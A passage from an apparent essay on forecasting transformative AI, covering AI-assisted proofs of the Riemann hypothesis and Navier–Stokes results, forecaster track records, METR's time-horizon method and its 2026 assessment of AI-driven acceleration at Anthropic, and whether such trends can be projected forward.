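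The best-checked of these proofs is that of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that work on Lean and its library of formal mathematics certified both the statement and the proof a day later. They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two further tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis. The certificate covers the classical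 hypothesis but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million Millennium Prize for the proof.

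OpenAI's September result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and fewer people have confirmed it. OpenAI formalized the full result in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In November, HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* described the proof as apparently correct but not yet fully vetted. The institute's rules also require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny. In October OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the rest could contain errors, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

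People and money still played a large part. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and he and Claude worked on it for about six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that the Navier–Stokes effort took $15 million and 10,000 AI systems, and describes the result as solving only part of the problem. A strict reader could therefore deny that AI has solved a Millennium problem alone. Even so, the median forecast of 2054 could be defended only on a very narrow reading of the question.

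### Who forecast best

In Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading the leaders' "in six months" as "in six to 18 months".

In January 2026, Amodei said that the industry was six to twelve months away from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Under Todd's rule, each end of that range could stretch by up to a factor of three, so the date could fall anywhere from July 2026 to January 2029. That adds only a couple of years because the forecast is so short. If the same factor applied to a forecast of AGI in four years, AGI could arrive anywhere from 2030 to 2038, and the near-term premise could fail even if the company leaders had been only "slightly"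 optimistic. Todd offers his rule only for short forecasts, and nobody yet has a record from which to derive one for long forecasts.

Todd is also judging forecasts from his own side of the debate. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He now reports that about three of the informal figures in that article were on track and three or four were too slow. Of five formal forecasts, three fell within his stated range and the other two were much too slow. He gave a Millennium-type result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He has little reason to hide these errors, since they all suggest that his side should have predicted faster progress. But he concedes that his median of $225 billion for AI company revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

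His scoring still deserves a good deal of weight, because the LEAP forecasts were on record before the results came in and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote the questions. He also gives a believable explanation for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. He also misread low scores. A score that has doubled from 2% to 4% will reach 8% and then 16% if it keeps doubling, but it is natural to expect 6% next.

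Some forecasters who expected fast progress did much better. Williams mentions Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for AI up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. One good scenario is modest evidence, though, because people forget the ones that failed.

### Predictions that came true late

Forecasters have also overestimated progress, especially on agents and automated coding. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged, by the company's own count in *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026). So the prediction was too early even for the company most likely to fulfil it, although it was a good guide to what was coming.

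Consumer agents disappointed more. In 2025, which Observer describes as the year of agents, OpenAI and Perplexity both launched web browsers that could act for the user, but both struggled to attract people. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, a shopping feature it tested with Walmart, also produced poor results. Walmart had more success with an assistant in its own app, which about half of the app's users have tried. Coding and research agents improved enormously over the same period.

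*AI 2027* is the best-documented case of a forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026 its authors estimated that progress had reached about two thirds of the pace in their scenario, and they moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. According to a comment quoted on the blog Second Thoughts, AI had sped up actual work by only 17% of the predicted amount, and the overall figure of 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue was then at 80% of the predicted level and has since exceeded it. By October Todd put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

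*Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's writers, suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning that they expected slower progress four times out of five. Kokotajlo's median forecast had already slipped to 2028 before publication. Progress at two thirds of the scenario's pace is therefore slower than the scenario but not far from what its writers expected.

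Kokotajlo moved his dates later in November 2025, and Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming during Trump's second term and never had been. By April 2026 Kokotajlo was moving his dates earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

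A good forecaster's estimates should respond to both fast and slow years, because someone who counts only one kind will reach the conclusion they started with. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because unusually fast progress that year had seemed quite possible and had not happened. The following year, after models exceeded expectations, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) moved towards shorter timelines.

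### From a surprising score to an arrival date

A very improbable event can still be weak evidence. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, or about 1 in 43, but 43 is not the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the gold was if transformative AI is near with how probable it was if AI is much harder than commonly assumed.

Suppose two superforecasters in 2022 each gave near-term AGI a 10% chance and the gold medal a 2.3% chance. If the first thought the gold was 4% likely with AGI near, she must have thought it about 2.1% likely otherwise. The gold was then 1.9 times as likely with AGI near, so seeing it raises her 10% to 17%. If the second thought it was 8% likely with AGI near and 1.7% likely otherwise, the ratio is 4.8, and his 10% rises to 35%. The result surprises both equally, but they update by different amounts because they had different beliefs about how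 strongly success in mathematics contests is linked to AGI.

A surprising score shows that forecasters misjudged the benchmark. They may have underestimated how advanced AI was, or overestimated how much general ability the benchmark required. The standard example of the second mistake is Deep Blue, which won at chess without general ability.

The December 2024 survey provides a rough check on whether forecasters who were wrong about mathematics were equally wrong about work in general. Its respondents expected a Millennium-type proof in about 29 years, but it took less than two, so they overestimated the wait by a factor of about 17. They also gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, which was 17 years away. If they had overestimated that wait by the same factor, such machines would have arrived around the end of 2025. None did, so the respondents overestimated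 the wait for the proof by a much larger factor than they can have overestimated the wait for these machines.

Mathematics and the large software tasks that changed the Redwood author's mind are also both easy to check, and AI does best at that kind of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that automatically scored tests leave out much of the mess of real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI for research. On these tasks, AI improved far more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends or *AI 2027* implied, and the gap was growing.

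It is harder to dismiss the fact that AI solved open problems at about the same time as it did well on FrontierMath. Todd had expected that AI might do well on difficult problems with known answers and still fail to produce new insights. That was a sensible reason to discount FrontierMath, and it implied that open problems would stay unsolved for some time after AI did well on the benchmark. The results of 2026 therefore count against one of the best arguments for ignoring benchmarks, at least in fields where a machine can check the answer.

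A November report by METR examines whether AI is speeding up AI development, a question closer to transformative AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up surprised even people who had expected rapid progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, under their most aggressive model less than three months earlier, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance.

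An acceleration of this kind is roughly what one would expect if AGI is near because AI will soon build better AI. It is considerably less likely if AGI is decades away, so the likelihood ratio should be higher than for any mathematics contest. But the data are worse. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and the report measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Naam's objection therefore applies to it as well. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

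### Chosen questions and moved goalposts

Forecasters can be surprised only on questions that someone asks, and the usual questions make it likely that AI will do better than forecast. People build a benchmark when AI does badly on it and researchers think it might soon do better. A score that starts near zero cannot fall much, so nearly all the large errors have to be underestimates. Nobody runs a tournament on whether AI will manage a hospital next year. If someone did, the answer "no" would surprise nobody and would not appear in lists of forecasting failures.

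Benchmarks can also change after people forecast scores on them. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of its problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Correct solutions fail when the answer key is wrong, so the earlier scores probably understated what AI could do, and part of the jump to 94% may come from the corrections. The corrections cannot account for most of the jump, since AI also proved open problems that year.

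The results also overlap. The Olympiad gold, FrontierMath and the two Millennium problems all concern mathematics, and similar training methods probably lie behind all of them. Multiplying by a separate likelihood ratio for each would therefore count some of the same evidence more than once. It makes more sense to use one ratio for the whole group, and about 3 to 5 seems defensible for mathematics and programming together. The ratio should be large because the results came so early and extended to open problems, but the ease of checking answers in these fields limits it. A ratio in this range raises a starting probability of 10% to between 25% and 36%.

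Sceptics have sometimes changed their tests after AI passed them. In July 2025, according to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Someone who said the results were impossible cannot then call them irrelevant without explaining why their impossibility had seemed to matter. Changing a test is legitimate when the old one measured something narrower than people believed, as with chess. But whoever changes it should admit that they misjudged what was hard, and say now which result would change their mind.

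People who expect transformative AI soon have the same duty. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argued that it was unlikely to come true and would have been better if it were more precise. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, that should count against the reasoning behind the prediction, even if progress in the meantime has been spectacular.

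### Current forecasts

Forecasts made in the past two years differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. The research group AI Impacts runs the surveys of AI researchers. The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast events, and its figure comes from a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project (2026). The most recent forecasts are those of Lifland and colleagues and of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

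| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast | Date and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2042 | December 2024; science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines that can fully automate every occupation | Even chance by 2098 | December 2024; same condition |
| LEAP | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | April–May 2026; only if it arrives before 2100 |
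| Metaculus | A general AI system, which in the site's main question must also pass a long conversation test and assemble a model car | Median February 2033 | September 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | November 2026; no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026; same condition |
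| Mowshowitz | A superhuman AI researcher | Below 50% during 2027, but not far below | November 2026 |

A superhuman AI researcher, in this sense, exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. That is much narrower than transformative AI, though it might lead there quickly. Automating all white-collar work is at least as demanding as LEAP's definition. The LEAP experts have a median of 2050 for nearly the same event to which Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds before 2028, so different wording cannot explain the gap. The LEAP median also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance, so it implies only about a 40% chance by 2050.

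The forecasts in the first two rows predate all the surprises, and LEAP's predate the Millennium results, so none of them can show how those forecasters would answer now. The Forecasting Research Institute itself, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. An expert who agrees but keeps the same date for AGI needs a reason to think that the errors concern only benchmarks. Naam's data are one such reason, and the slow progress of AI in most firms is another. But a median that hardly moves after so many misses in one direction suggests that the panel has updated too little.

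Even people who watch AI closely have found this difficult. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR researcher wrote in February that the software forecasts for 2026 she had published on 14 January already felt much too conservative. Carlsmith describes a likely cause. He had expected language models to improve quickly but was still startled when he first used a new one, as if he had only half believed his own forecast. Mowshowitz discusses the reaction to METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). He thinks many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months before, and notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before the report.

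He also worries that some of them are now going too far. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new dates, and they published quickly, warning that their modelling might contain errors. Their previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), had shortened their timelines only slightly in August and expressed somewhat more confidence in the method. A method whose estimates move so far in three months because of one partly redacted report cannot be very reliable, even if the direction is right. The agreement among alarmed forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because they belong to a small community and are reacting to the same document. It is still worth asking, as Baumann did in 2018, whether more people believe in short timelines than one would expect if short timelines were wrong.

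The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will soon provide a test. Suppose its supporters give it a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 5%. If it comes true, the odds favouring the supporters' view over the sceptic's rise 12-fold. If 2027 ends without it, those odds fall to 40/95, or about 0.42, of what they were. A deliberate slowdown would make the test invalid, because the forecast assumes there won't be one.

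## Whether measured trends can be projected to transformative AI

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 rest largely on lines that people draw through past measurements and extend into the future. The argument for transformative AI from such lines has four premises:

1. AI capability, on some measure, grows at a steady or rising rate.
2. The measure tracks the abilities that would transform the world.
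3. At that rate, AI will reach the level needed for transformation within a few years.
4. Nothing stops the growth or slows it much before then.

If all four are true, transformative AI is near. Much of the public argument is about how fast the trend is rising, but it is harder to show that the trend measures the right thing.

### How METR builds a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring long-term trends because AI systems soon reach the top score, and scores on the harder replacement test are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR addressed this in 2025 by putting tasks from several tests on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, on this scale, that it completes at a stated success rate.

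METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

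P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task of length t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about four hours. A curve with b = 1 fits both figures. If the curve kept that shape for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of under ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

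Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary, low bar that leaves out reliability, the main weakness of current AI. He is right that people who need dependable work should not rely on the headline figure. But METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and it expects the same at higher levels. If so, a stricter standard gives a later date but a similar trend. Going from 50% to 99% on the curve above takes between six and seven doublings, or a little over two years if horizons double every four months and nearly four years if they double every seven.

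The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people also misread it as the time an AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A model's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on each two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying helps with only some failures.

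### From 16 hours to a working year

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. METR has since corrected an error in its curve-fitting, so these figures are approximate.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours, so reaching it from 16 hours takes almost exactly seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). That takes 28 months at one doubling every four months, or 49 months at one every seven. At 80% reliability, the starting point is four hours, so reaching a working year takes nine doublings. The table starts from May 2026, when METR published the Mythos result.

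| Doubling time | One-year tasks at 50% success | One-year tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2028 | July 2028 |
| 4 months | September 2028 | May 2029 |
| 7 months | June 2030 | August 2031 |

Every date in the table is well before 2036, so even the slow trend, taken at face value, supports the near-term premise. A sceptic gains little by arguing over whether horizons double every four months or every seven.

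The target of a working year is a guess. Marcus points out that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years, so an AI limited to much shorter tasks would leave a large part of the job undone. The year of work would also have to be a single connected task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A year-long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

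Because growth is exponential, a large error in the target shifts the projected date only modestly. If the true target is ten times as long, the trend needs another 3.3 doublings, which adds 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work but very different horizons, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten. If AI's horizon in a field is a thousand times shorter than in software, that field lags by ten doublings, or between three and six years. On a steady trend, some occupations could therefore remain largely unchanged well into the 2030s, after AI had completely changed others.

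### Why the newest values are unreliable

METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks on both sides of that point. The best models now complete most of the hardest tasks, so the upper end of the estimate depends on a few results.

METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, double that of the previous leader two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical accident.

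The human times are also weak for the longest tasks, where they matter most. METR's suite had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed the suite in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Largely because of that change, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though no new model had appeared.

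None of this casts much doubt on the growth from 2019 to 2025, when horizons rose from seconds to hours. That rise took more than ten doublings, and an error of a factor of two in one measurement changes the count by only one. But this uncertainty does mean the horizon chart can't show whether growth sped up or slowed during 2026, which is what forecasters most want to know.

### A broader index

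The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before, with growth speeding up around April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, later that year. To test whether the acceleration in the ECI was real, Epoch AI compared eight growth curves, including a straight line, under four ways of choosing which models to count. Its main conclusions held under all four.

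The faster growth began at about the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and trained them with much more reinforcement learning, or automatic trial and error. That is a reason to doubt that the rate will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies could increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning very quickly because it started as a very small share of their total, but that once the share is large, it can grow only as fast as the total. Even so, the essay's median date for AGI was only three years away.

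A jump in a single model can also mislead. After Mythos Preview appeared, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one of the likelier explanations for the jump was that Anthropic had trained a much bigger model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company that makes such a leap gets some of next year's progress early, and can't repeat the leap every few months. Todd doubted that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to explain the jump, though he could not rule it out. METR investigated that possibility directly later in the year.

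### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, after its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to the passages Mowshowitz reproduces, the company gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff numbers, counts of code written, and about 15 interviews. METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted it.

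The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's plainer summary of this result, that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two. METR's wider range for the speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, also takes non-public evidence into account.

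Unreleased models affected the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7-times speed-up Anthropic had reported with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models. Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

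METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR estimates that AI caused 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026, but other causes had probably played a large part at the end of 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

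Other estimates of AI's contribution differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. The effect on overall progress should have been smaller, since that estimate covers only engineering. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful if AI writes more lines to do the same job.

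Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR was right to treat this as very weak evidence. In a trial that METR (2025) described, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, but believed that the tools had made them faster. And in May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for drawing conclusions about risk from a small staff survey with coarse questions.

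The result partly supersedes what Anthropic said a few weeks earlier. The company has promised stricter safeguards once AI lets it make two years' progress in one. In August it did not believe its models had reached that point, and as late as September it found no sustained doubling. METR saw both the public and private versions of the August risk report, and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. After reading the new report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. But an interval that starts at 1.5 doesn't establish a doubling, and METR's judgement covers only tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers.

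*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints in German METR's reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. It may be too high because AECI favours tasks that a computer can check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast afterwards. It may be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because AECI sometimes understates improvements that matter in practice. Model 2, for example, scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on AECI, or about a month's progress, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes a big jump on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

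The projection argument concerns the best AI anywhere, so it matters whether Anthropic started slowly. A company that is catching up can double its own pace while the frontier advances as before, and Naam thinks this accounts for much of Anthropic's acceleration. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. METR's attribution deserves more weight for Anthropic because METR saw the internal data and the economists did not. Even so, a doubling at one company is weaker evidence of a doubling across the field.

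### Reliable tasks at OpenAI and Google

METR's test tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of the differences: a computer scores every task, no other agents take part, few tasks require care with a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, which is too strong because tidy tasks are a large part of programming. But METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. When it ran an agent on a few real software tasks in 2025, the code often passed every test but very rarely passed a human review.

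Outsiders had little idea how large this gap was inside an AI company until September 2026, when OpenAI published AI's success rate on its researchers' actual tasks from January to July, by task length and month. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with Gemini 4 Argon, and in November OpenAI extended its series and revised its method. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* used these figures to test the benchmark trends. It found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 16-minute figure is higher than OpenAI's own because Naam allowed for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faults in the AI's tools.

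He compared these lengths with those the benchmarks implied. Among models that METR had measured, the 80% time horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on Epoch's index. Extending this rule to the newer models gives horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, 41 times Google's. *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

The benchmark figures in this comparison are extrapolated, because METR had not measured those horizons. Part of the gap also comes from how METR times people. The professionals it hires are new to each task, like freelance contractors, and someone who knows the project well might finish up to ten times faster. This still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam credits METR with recognising the problem and working on it, including in a report published the same day as his essay.

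Data from Anthropic's users provide some independent support. *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, an article in the online magazine The Decoder, describes the company's analysis of two million exchanges with Claude from November 2025. The article reports that Claude succeeded less often on more complex work, and that Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of productivity gains. The Claude models in the analysis are now a year old, so it is better evidence that complexity lowers Claude's success rate than of the size of that effect today.

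A constant gap, even a large one, would change the projection little. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay the dates in the earlier table by between 15 months and three years. Naam makes the same point, noting that a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. His finding that the gap grew between June and October matters more, because if performance on real work improves more slowly than benchmark scores, the delay gets longer every year.

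### How both findings can be true

METR found that AI was making a company's research much faster, and Naam found that AI could reliably do only very short pieces of research on its own. Both findings can be true, because a researcher can gain a great deal from an assistant who handles only short jobs.

Suppose a researcher's work consists of pieces that take 16 minutes each, and that AI gets 80% of them right. Writing the request and checking the answer takes five minutes, and the researcher does the failed pieces by hand. The average time per piece is then:

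5 + 0.2 × 16 = 8.2 minutes

The work goes almost twice as fast, even though the AI never does a task longer than 16 minutes by itself. If only half the work can be divided up like this, the researcher is still about 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range. The speedup depends on quick checking, and it disappears if the request and the check together take 13 minutes.

This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less by contributing independently. Both findings would hold if researchers can divide much of their work into short, checkable tasks and the resulting progress shows up mostly on short, checkable tasks too.

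The two also describe different companies and different models. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures, while METR included models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The mix of tasks may also have shifted. If staff give AI harder jobs as they come to trust it, its success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat while the AI improves. The published success rates are too high if staff don't give it the jobs they expect it to fail.

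METR's assessment therefore supports the premise that capability grows at a steady or rising rate, at least on well-specified tasks. Naam's level comparison challenges the premise that the measure tracks what matters. His growth comparison is a more serious challenge because it suggests that the rate is also lower on a better measure. If he is right about the rate, even proof that benchmark scores are growing faster would not justify the projection.

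### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

The fastest forecasts rely on doubling times getting shorter through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. The Indian Express defines this strictly, as an AI designing and developing its successor with no human involvement. Nobody has shown that this is happening at Anthropic, where people still direct the research. If METR's attribution is right, recursive self-improvement has already begun in a looser sense, with people still involved.

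AI can speed up research without producing runaway growth. If the pace of progress doubles and then holds steady, the remaining wait for transformative AI is halved. The pace keeps rising only if each generation of AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the research slows it down.

Suppose a company needs six months to build a new generation of AI, and each generation lets it build the next in four fifths of the time. The intervals are then 6, 4.8, 3.84 months and so on, and any number of generations would take less than 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months in total. In practice, the time needed to train a model would limit how short the intervals could get, but progress could be extremely fast before then. Now suppose that each generation also needs 25% more research than the one before. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the two effects cancel and every generation takes six months. A fairly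 small difference in how quickly research gets harder can therefore determine whether progress accelerates dramatically or stays steady.

METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power. After its weeks at Anthropic, it reported no strong diminishing returns and no important bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it. The four-month trend would also take 28 months to reach a working year, well beyond the 12 that METR considered, and the supply of money and chips could become a limit before then.

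Direct tests of AI as an independent researcher have been less impressive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one in which METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% had cost them about $2,500 worth of work. Six AI models each got up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which people and AI achieve equal gains. It was $3,300 at best, and above that people achieved more for the same money. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models. But starting from a highly optimised record is typical of real research, where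 the easy gains have already been made.

Some observers still expect AI to take over AI research soon. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he quotes Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. These projections extend Anthropic's own ratings of how much of its work Claude leads. That share can rise quickly while AI takes over the well-specified parts, then level off at the parts that Naam's data suggest are hard. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Such contributions would be better evidence than another rise in AECI that AI is starting to do the hard parts.

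### How fast real work would have to improve

OpenAI's real tasks are a more demanding starting point for the projection than METR's benchmark. Starting from 16-minute tasks at 80% success in October 2026, we can calculate how quickly task length would have to double to reach a given target by October 2036, the latest date that fits the near-term premise. We can do the same calculation for October 2046, and if task length doubled more slowly than that rate, the date AI reached the target would fit the difficulty premise.

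| Target at 80% success | Doublings needed | Reached by 2036 if the length doubles at least every | Reached only after 2046 if doubling takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 8.6 | 14 months | 28 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 12.9 | 9 months | 19 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 16.2 | 7 months | 15 months |

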